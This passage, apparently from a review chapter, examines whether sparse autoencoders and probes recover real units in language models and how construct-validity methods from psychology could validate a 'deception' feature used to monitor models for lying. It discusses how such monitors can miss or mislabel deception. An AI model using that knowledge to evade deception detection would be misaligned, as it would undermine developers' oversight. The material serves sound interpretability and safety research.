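Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs could supply canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added features one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Features that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while those that increased the error duplicated information the smaller SAE already had.

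Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below that threshold when compared with the 768-feature SAE. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller SAE did worse on texts containing the phrase, so it was missing information rather than just representing it more coarsely.

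"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features can be broken down. It trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, using the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary as data points. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to represent each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given a description of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2.

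The evidence for incompleteness is strong, but the evidence that features can be broken down is weaker, since the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-SAE would also split a genuine unit for Einstein if its direction were partly aligned with the one for "scientist". Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not test very large dictionaries. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

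### What the best possible dictionary looks like

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that splitting and absorption result from minimising the loss, not from poor training, at least for SAEs with the standard penalty. A dictionary that minimises this loss cannot contain a feature that is active only when another is, so "Labrador" and "dog" can't both keep their natural meanings. Either "dog" splits into breeds, or it comes to mean "a dog of any breed without its own feature". In both cases, the resulting categories exclude each other. The absence of a general "dog" feature is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

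Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops. In the earlier example, the sparsity penalty for the activation (3, 4) was 7λ with two features and 5λ with one that pointed at it. The same kind of reduction is available for any data point with two active features, as long as the dictionary has room for another feature. With unlimited room, the best dictionary has one feature for each direction in which data points lie, as seen from the constant vector $b_0$. The argument covers ideal solutions, which an ordinary encoder may not reach.

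Dictionary size matters for concepts that vary continuously. In GPT-2, the reconstructed activations for the names of the weekdays form a loop. Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle of radius one, and only one feature may be active at a time. With 6 evenly spaced features, the largest squared error is 0.25. With 12 it is 0.07, and with 24 it is 0.02. The error keeps falling as features are added, so it can't determine how many to use. If all hues are equally common, the features can also be rotated together without changing the average error, so one SAE might have a feature centred on red and another might have one on either side of it. Allowing two active features removes the error, but the features can still be rotated. They would still be easy to name, much as a researcher can name classes made by dividing a continuum of readers.

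### Learning coarse and fine features together

If the standard loss causes the problem, changing the loss may fix it. Bussmann and colleagues changed it in their Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The largest had 65,536 features. It reconstructed the activations separately from the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set, and training minimised the sum of the five errors.

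Suppose "deception" is among the first 2,048 features and "lying" comes later. If absorption keeps "deception" off during lies, the smallest dictionary has no feature to represent their deceptive part, and its error rises. This added error can outweigh the sparsity gained from absorption.

On Gemma 2 2B with 40 active features, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same kind. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard one needed three. But it accounted for slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. On most tests it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse.

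These are good results for anyone who needs a general feature that covers all the cases it should. They don't show that any one dictionary size is privileged, because the researchers chose the five sizes themselves. To show that, they would have to move the boundaries between sizes and find that the same general features still appeared together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

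### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a correct dictionary exists. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a fixed set of $M$. If inputs explore every combination of $K$ atoms fully enough, and no small group of atoms is close to linearly dependent, the atoms are unique in a strong sense. No other such dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and a dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$.

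A real SAE probably has far fewer than $M$ features. Peng and colleagues prove that it should still recover the most common atoms if the number of active features is right. They also prove that a larger SAE should keep those atoms and add rarer ones. Their guarantee covers a shrinking share of the dictionary as it grows, although recovery in simulations was much better than the guarantee.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match, at a cosine of 0.7, in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of the directions were shared.

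The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. The table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" was active on inputs with each of four beginnings.

| Features | Active at once | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

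The feature came back, but the largest dictionary also had four times as many active features. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too tight a sparsity limit. That could also explain some of what Leask and colleagues found, since none of their GPT-2 SAEs averaged more than 44 active features.

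Dorrell expects features to keep splitting indefinitely as the dictionary grows, while Peng and colleagues expect splitting to stop at features that cannot be split further. The results differ because their assumptions do. Dorrell lets the dictionary grow until it can give every data point its own feature. Peng and colleagues assume inputs too varied for any finite dictionary to do this, and they fix the number of active features instead of penalizing it. Real SAEs fall between these cases, with many features but far more data points.

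Continuous concepts do not necessarily refute the theory. Peng and colleagues show that correlations between the strengths of ordinary features are enough to produce curved surfaces, and that small sets of features recover such surfaces for dates and colours. The surfaces are therefore compatible with atoms, but a network that really used a continuous hue could produce much the same surfaces.

If one dictionary size were special, any features beyond $M$ should stay inactive or duplicate others, and the number of distinct, active features should agree across seeds and training texts. Peng and colleagues have not found such a limit. They say that $M$ is unknown and likely very large, and their bigger dictionaries kept adding finer features. They also have not yet tested the theory on activations inside a model that generates text.

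### Does anything play the part of the BIC?

The closest counterpart to the BIC is description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the activations by way of the SAE. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a rough upper bound for one token:

$$K(B+\log_2 M).$$

Here $K$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits for each strength, and $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to identify which of the $M$ features is active. A larger dictionary may need fewer active features, but identifying each one takes more bits.

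For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, the bound is about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens takes about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The SAE therefore needs the fewest bits, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

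Minimizing description length, unlike maximizing sparsity, can discourage splitting. Suppose two on/off features are each active on 10% of inputs. Adding a third feature that replaces them when both are active always reduces the average number of active features. If the two are independent, however, the third feature lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, it shortens the description to 0.69 bits.

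Absorption is a harder case. Suppose 10% of inputs are deceptive and 4% are lies. With an ordinary code, separate on/off features for deception and lying take 0.71 bits. If the deception feature has a hole, meaning that it stays off for lies, they take 0.57 bits, so description length favours the hole too. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a code arranged as a tree, which records whether the lying feature is on only when the deception feature is on. The version without a hole then also takes 0.57 bits, and is very slightly shorter than the version with one. The choice of code therefore affects which features look best, as the assumed shape of the classes does when researchers use the BIC.

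Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method only on images of handwritten digits, where the shortest description used features resembling pen strokes. Wider dictionaries tended to store whole digits, and narrower ones used small fragments. The method also compares only SAEs with the same reconstruction error, so the researcher must first decide how much error to accept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it therefore can't be used to choose the sparsity of a dictionary of fixed size. Their own cosine measure addresses that choice, but they recommend it more for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one.

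The best dictionary size depends on what the dictionary is for. Someone who wants to detect deception in general needs a feature that activates on every kind of lie, and can test for this with labelled examples of each kind. Someone studying the different ways of lying may prefer a larger dictionary that separates them.

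## Do the methods recover the right states when these are known in advance?

Since SAEs from different training runs can agree and still be wrong, researchers also test their methods on data whose hidden states they know. They build a process that generates the data, give its output to a network, and look for the process's states in the activations.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

Many of these experiments use a hidden Markov model (HMM), which produces a sequence of tokens while moving at random among a fixed set of hidden states. Each token and each move depend only on the current state. A hidden state is therefore like a latent class that can change with every token.

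Suppose an HMM has two states. At each step it produces a token, A or B, and then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. State 1 produces A 80% of the time, and state 2 produces A 20% of the time.

An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the tokens can work out how likely each state is. At the start, each state has a probability of 0.5. If the first token is A, the probability that it came from state 1 is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Since the HMM may have switched states afterwards, the probability that it is now in state 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The observer repeats the calculation after every token.

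| Tokens so far | Probability of state 1 | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| A, B | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| B, A | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The probabilities of all the hidden states together make up the belief state. (The "belief" is the ideal observer's, and the term implies nothing about what a network believes.) If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief state after token $x$ is

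$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where the entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an HMM in state $i$ produces $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by $\mathbf 1$, a column of ones, adds up the entries of the numerator. For the first A, the numerator is (0.37, 0.13) and the denominator 0.5, which gives (0.74, 0.26).

### Belief states in small transformers

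Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, on the output of a three-state HMM called Mess3. Each belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each state, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to predict the probabilities from the 64 activations in the last layer, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the rest. When the researchers randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so regression alone can't produce the pattern.

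In Mess3, as in the two-state example, a probe that seems to recover the hidden state may only be recovering the network's next-token prediction. In the two-state table, the probability that the next token is A always equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of state 1, so a linear probe that recovers one will recover the other. Any network that predicts the next token well must contain the next-token probability.

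In other processes, different beliefs about the hidden state can give the same next-digit prediction. Suppose an HMM repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit, and an observer joins at an unknown point. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit is next. After 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next digit has a 50% chance of being 1 in both cases, but the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A network that kept only its next-digit prediction would therefore predict the following digit less accurately.

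Shai and colleagues tested a process in which two random digits precede a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the belief states explained 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances in the network, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. But the regression recovered the belief states only when it used the activations of all layers together, rather than one layer at a time.

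A network also does not have to store belief states in a form that linear probes can read. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. They did not test how their trained network computes its belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention, which moves information between tokens, builds them up.

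### Does the output determine the hidden states?

An HMM is a latent variable model, so the question of identifiability arises again. In the late 1960s Petrie proved that HMMs are generically identifiable up to label swapping if the number of states is known. Allman and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Kruskal's theorem. They single out one hidden state in the middle of a sequence. The tokens before it, the token it produces and the tokens after it are independent given that state, so they can serve as the theorem's three variables.

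Their proof also shows how long the sequences have to be. For $r$ states and $\kappa$ possible tokens, the exact distribution of $2k+1$ consecutive tokens is enough if

$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1}\ge r.$$

For ten states, that means 19 consecutive tokens if there are two possible tokens, but only 7 if there are three.

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) proves that three consecutive observations are enough under two conditions. No state's distribution of observations may be a weighted sum of the others', and the matrix of probabilities for moving between states must have full rank. The two-state example satisfies both. But if it switched state with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, each state would be independent of the last, the tokens would look like tosses of a fair coin, and no amount of data would reveal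 the states.

These theorems cover HMMs in which each token depends only on the current state. In the HMMs used in the transformer experiments, the token can also depend on the next state. With two states and two tokens, such an HMM has six free parameters, but the probabilities of its output sequences typically determine only four numbers, so infinitely many HMMs produce the same sequences with the same probabilities.

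For example, the two-state HMM could produce each token just after each state transition instead of just before. Every sequence would keep the same probability, but after one A the probability of state 1 would be 0.80 instead of 0.74. Each value in the original model is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the value in the new one, so a linear probe that fits one set of belief states fits the other equally well. We therefore can't determine from the probe's success which model's hidden states the network tracks.

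Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, get a unique answer by allowing generalized HMMs, whose hidden quantities need not be probabilities. The smallest such model for a given process is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. The sequences therefore determine a space in which each history has its place, much as test scores can determine the space of factors but not its axes.

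Networks seem to learn this space even when it doesn't correspond to any list of states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and an older kind of network on sequences that a small generalized HMM can produce but no HMM with finitely many states can. In both kinds of network, the activations matched the geometry of the generalized HMM. These data contain no finite set of classes for a researcher to find and name.

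### Belief states in large language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for belief states in existing language models. The researchers prompted six open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states.

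Those percentages overstate the evidence. When the researchers used simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the one before, probes could still recover much of what the original HMM's belief states would have been. A regression can find a lot in activations with thousands of dimensions. Comparing the two kinds of sequences is more informative. For most of the HMMs, probes did better on the real sequences than on the simplified ones. In two of the four families of HMMs, they also did better than next-token predictions could explain. In a third family, this depended on the HMM. In the fourth, Mess3, no linear probe could show a difference.

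Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten letters with a different one. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief state, while inserting a random belief state did not produce the shift. This is good evidence that the models use this part of the activations. But a belief state includes the information needed to predict the next token, and that information alone could have caused the shift. The experiment does not show whether the models use the rest of the belief state for later predictions.

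### Several hidden processes at once

A sentence can be about science, in the past tense and flattering at once, so researchers also need to know whether networks represent such properties separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five hidden processes running side by side. Each combination of the processes' five outputs had its own token, 432 in all, and nothing about a token showed that it combined several outputs.

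Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional hidden space. A network that tracked every combination would need $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, whereas one that tracked each process separately would need only $5\times2=10$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. Each process had roughly its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. An SAE feature is a single direction, so describing each process would take more than one feature.

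The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so what it infers about one process depends on the others, and tracking the processes separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations later spread into more dimensions if there was a lot of noise, but with 20% random tokens they stayed close to the representation that tracks each process separately. Separate representations of two concepts are therefore weak evidence that the concepts are unrelated in the training data.

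### Black and white, or mine and yours?

In the HMM experiments, the researchers knew from theory what to look for. Experiments with the board game Othello show what can happen when researchers look for the wrong categories. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They tried to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly and small nonlinear classifiers did much better, so the network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way.

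In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then worked well.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

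$$c=m\,t.$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions, a linear probe can read either one. But no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ separates black discs from white ones, because "mine" switches between black and white every turn. A nonlinear classifier can separate them by multiplying $m$ and $t$. The network's categories also suit its task, because the rules for legal moves are the same for both players when the board is described from the mover's side.

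The network already contained all the information about colour, but under categories that the first researchers hadn't tried. Someone who finds no linear direction for "deception" could be in the same position. For example, the network might represent whether a statement conflicts with what the listener already thinks, and combine that with something else. In Othello, a researcher can use the rules of the game to decide which alternatives to try, and can check them against the true board.

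### When concepts occur together

SAEs don't need labels, so they might avoid the problem of choosing the wrong ones. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in 2026) tested both SAEs and probes on concepts that tend to occur together.

They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. They generated 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and ran them through two existing language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They kept the language models fixed and varied the text used to train the SAEs and probes, so that the correlation between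 science and positive sentiment ranged from 0 to 1.

For each value of a concept, such as "science", the researchers picked the SAE feature that correlated best with it in the training text. They then measured that correlation on test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated with each other. A feature that partly tracked "positive" instead of "science" would have a lower correlation with "science" on these sentences.

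Probes did much better than SAEs. The performance of probes and one SAE design stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5, but above that most methods got worse, including the probes. For two concepts with equally common values, such as voice and tense, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of sentences are either past and passive or present and active. A probe can use the other 25% to learn the difference between the concepts. At a correlation of 0.9, it can use only 5%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with voice and tense, the probes' performance dropped sharply from 0.9 upward.

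An SAE trained on differences between pairs of sentences performed well until the correlation between the two concepts reached 1, when nothing in the training text could separate them. This SAE used the models' last layer, while the others used a middle layer, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When Mueller and colleagues trained probes on a limited number of SAE features, performance typically improved until the probes used about ten. With standard ReLU SAEs, it was still improving at 50. A researcher who picks the single best feature for "science" will therefore miss part of the concept.

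That isn't necessarily the SAE's mistake. The grammar makes a sentence scientific by choosing from lists of phrases, and a language model may well represent theories, experts and findings separately. The researchers know the correct labels for their sentences, but they don't know which units the language model uses. (In the artificial activations of the seed experiments, by contrast, the true directions were known but there was no language model.)

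### Separate features with shared effects

If a feature responds only to science, we might expect steering with it to change only how scientific the text is. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in training. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how much every concept changed. Selectivity is the size of the change in the target divided by the summed sizes of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The table gives the averages.

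| SAE | Correlation in training text | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Trained on differences | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. These are spread over seven to nine unrelated values, depending on the target, so each changes on average about half as much as the target does. The best features were much more selective, scoring between 0.61 and 2.74 depending on the SAE and the model. Training on strongly correlated text did not make the averages consistently worse, so correlation can't be the main cause of the side effects.

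The features barely interacted, however. When the researchers steered with two at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every case. But if one feature raises the score for science by 2 and another, for positive sentiment, raises it by 0.5, the two together raise it by 2.5, and the sentiment feature still changes how scientific the text is. Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two features occupy separate parts of the activation space doesn't show that they control separate concepts.

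The measurements come from probes rather than the text that the models went on to write. Five times the maximum is also a large change, and smaller changes might have fewer side effects relative to the intended effect. Even so, the features had passed the usual test of responding to one concept, and that test did not predict what steering would do.

### From known states to deception

Recovery succeeded when researchers knew which states to look for and had the correct value for every input. It was also easier when the network predicted well. In the small transformers, the belief states became clearer as the predictions improved. The smallest model that Balcells and colleagues tested gave weaker results, and it often predicted no better than a rule based on the previous letter.

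Recovery worked in models with billions of parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to prevent it. But those models read sequences of two or three letters, from HMMs chosen for being fairly predictable. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that the belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than a network has. The network would have to compress them, and nobody knows what it would discard. It would also be impossible in practice to calculate the correct belief states for comparison.

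In principle, an HMM with infinitely many states could generate any text, so language has hidden states in this formal sense. But "deception" need not be one of them or a simple combination of them. People may also disagree about which texts are deceptive. If a probe fails, the cause could therefore be the network, the labels or the kind of probe, and there is no known true state to check against, as there is in a board game.

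Correlation is easier to handle because researchers can measure it without knowing the true states. Mueller and colleagues recommend looking for what tends to accompany the target concept. If most deceptive texts in a collection are also hostile or about money, adding friendly lies and honest texts about money would give a probe the examples it needs to distinguish deception from hostility and from the topic of money.

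## What shows that a score measures the construct it is named after?

Psychologists have always had to judge their tests without a correct record of how anxious or intelligent each person is. Experts can't supply one, because they are fallible too. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test score could be as good a sign of rigidity as the straightened blotter.

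### Predictions in place of a correct answer

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test called X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as the possibility that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat more because they mind failing more.

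Further correlations help to decide what a score measures. In the example, X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking. Patients with anxiety have the highest average scores and people with psychopathic personalities the lowest. X barely correlates with social class, career aims or values, which would be surprising if it measured ambition.

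The anxiety interpretation survives because a theory of anxiety fits all of these results, including the correlations near zero. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, meaning a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect a construct to observable things and to other constructs. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so learning more about anxiety means adding laws or making them more exact. When a prediction fails, either the test or the network may be wrong, and researchers have some freedom to choose which to revise. But if predictions keep failing, they can't go on claiming that the test measures the construct.

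The nomological network doesn't always predict high correlations. Older children do better on intelligence tests, but Cronbach and Meehl would have distrusted a test item that correlated at 0.95 with age in an elementary school, since some younger children should outscore some older ones.

Validity also comes in degrees. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least 36% (0.60²) of that variance reflects creativity. The true share would be between 36% and 84%.

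A theory of deception might predict that a feature labelled "deception" scores higher when a model lies than when it makes an honest mistake, and that the score doesn't change when the subject of an honest text shifts from gardening to fraud. But people have to agree on the theory first. Cronbach and Meehl describe one researcher who counts only overt assault as aggressiveness and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness could convince the first that it doesn't. Two researchers could disagree about a deception feature in the same way if only one of them counted misleading truths as deception.

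### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a standard procedure, based on the observation that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test for the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected each child's general reputation. A researcher who saw only the peer ratings could have mistaken the correlation between courtesy and honesty for a fact about the children's character.

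Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to put all the correlations in one table. Different measures of the same trait should correlate substantially, which is convergent evidence. This correlation should also be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method, and higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. These comparisons supply discriminant evidence. (They also wanted the traits to be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher used, but checking a pattern takes at least three traits.)

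In an example with invented numbers, a model writes 500 texts, and human raters score each one for how deceptive and how fictional it is. A researcher has an SAE feature for fiction-writing and two candidate features for deception, called P and Q.

| Correlation between | Trait | Method | With P | With Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" feature and human rating of deception | Same | Different | 0.55 | 0.40 |
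| Fiction feature and human rating of fiction | Same | Different | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| "Deception" feature and fiction feature | Different | Same | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Human ratings of deception and fiction | Different | Same | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Deception" feature and human rating of fiction | Different | Different | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Fiction feature and human rating of deception | Different | Different | 0.13 | 0.13 |

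The results for P support its name. Its correlation with the deception ratings is 0.55, and none of the correlations between different traits is above 0.20. Q correlates more strongly with the fiction ratings and the fiction feature than with the deception ratings, so it may respond to any invented content, including lies. Q's result in the first row is also respectable, and a researcher who looked only at that row might have accepted its name.

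The result depends on choosing the right rival. If the second trait had been cookery instead of fiction, Q might have passed.

Some real tests have failed in the same way as Q. In 1936 Robert Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence alongside one of ordinary mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged some of the results by type of task: memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social intelligence scores correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly with the mental alertness score for the same type of task, at 0.31 to 0.48. Campbell and Fiske found no support in the data for social intelligence as a separate trait.

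The methods in the table should also be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two SAEs that differ only in their random seeds is close to the reliability end. Human ratings are a much more independent check on a feature, unless the researcher chose the feature because it agreed with those ratings.

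### How unreliability limits the evidence

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the true scores. Random errors add to the variance of each measure, but if they are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance between measures. They therefore weaken, or attenuate, the correlation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true scores, and $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the observed correlation is

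$$r_{XY}=\rho\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}.$$

Suppose the SAE features have a reliability of 0.5 and the human ratings 0.8. Even if a feature and a rating measured the same thing, so that $\rho=1$, their observed correlation would be √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. P's correlation of 0.55 with the deception ratings would therefore be close to that maximum, and would imply a correlation of about 0.87 between the true scores.

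The same correction makes Q look worse. Its observed correlation with the fiction feature was 0.42, but two scores with a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate above 0.5 if their errors are independent. Dividing 0.42 by this maximum gives a correlation of 0.84 between the true scores. Without the correction, random error can make two nearly identical features look like measures of different things.

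The correction is inaccurate if the errors are correlated. For example, if long texts raise both the feature's score and the raters' suspicion, the observed correlation can exceed the supposed maximum. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent update of Campbell and Fiske's method, builds in the correction by estimating correlations between latent variables, each with several indicators, and using those correlations in the method's comparisons.

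Researchers can also raise reliability by averaging scores across paraphrases of each text. With four paraphrases and independent errors, the reliability of the average is 4 × 0.5/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, which raises the maximum correlation with the human ratings from 0.63 to 0.80.

Paraphrases test a feature's reliability better than repetition does, because the same text run through the same network gives practically the same score every time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review first posted in June 2025, describes a study in which language models reversed many of their apparent moral preferences when the researchers renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". That study looked at the models' answers, but the same check works for internal scores.

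A reliable score can still be invalid. Lin compares such a score to the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which is the same maximum each time and reveals little about the water. Language models may likewise give consistent answers to a well-known personality questionnaire because its items were in their training data. Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological traits.

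Lin's "dual-validity" framework requires evidence both that a score means what its name implies and that the study's design supports any claim about cause and effect. Stronger claims require more evidence. A researcher who uses a language model to sort texts may only need to show that it is accurate and reliable, but one who claims that the model itself is anxious has to show that the construct of anxiety applies to it at all.

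### Validity as an argument for an interpretation

Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself, and that the evidence for that interpretation forms an argument. This is now the view in the professional standards for educational and psychological testing.

The standards recognise five kinds of evidence. For a deception feature, a researcher could ask:

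- **Content:** do the test texts include bluffs and misleading truths as well as outright lies?
- **Response processes:** does the score arise from the kind of computation that the name implies?
- **Internal structure:** do scores on different kinds of deception go together as the theory predicts?
- **Relations to other variables:** does the score correlate with what it should, and not with what it shouldn't?
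- **Consequences:** what happens if a developer relies on the score?

A score can be good enough for one use and not for another. Suppose a developer has time to read 1% of a model's conversations and chooses them by their score on a feature for lying. If the chosen conversations contain more lies than a random sample would, the feature is useful, even if it misses most lies. The developer would need far stronger evidence to certify that the model never lied.

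The usual objection to Messick and Kane's account is that it is too broad. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it makes validity depend on so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it is hard to tell where validity is established. The account also gives little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. So for a construct like "deception", the account is better seen as adding to Cronbach and Meehl's than as replacing it.

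### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore argue that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

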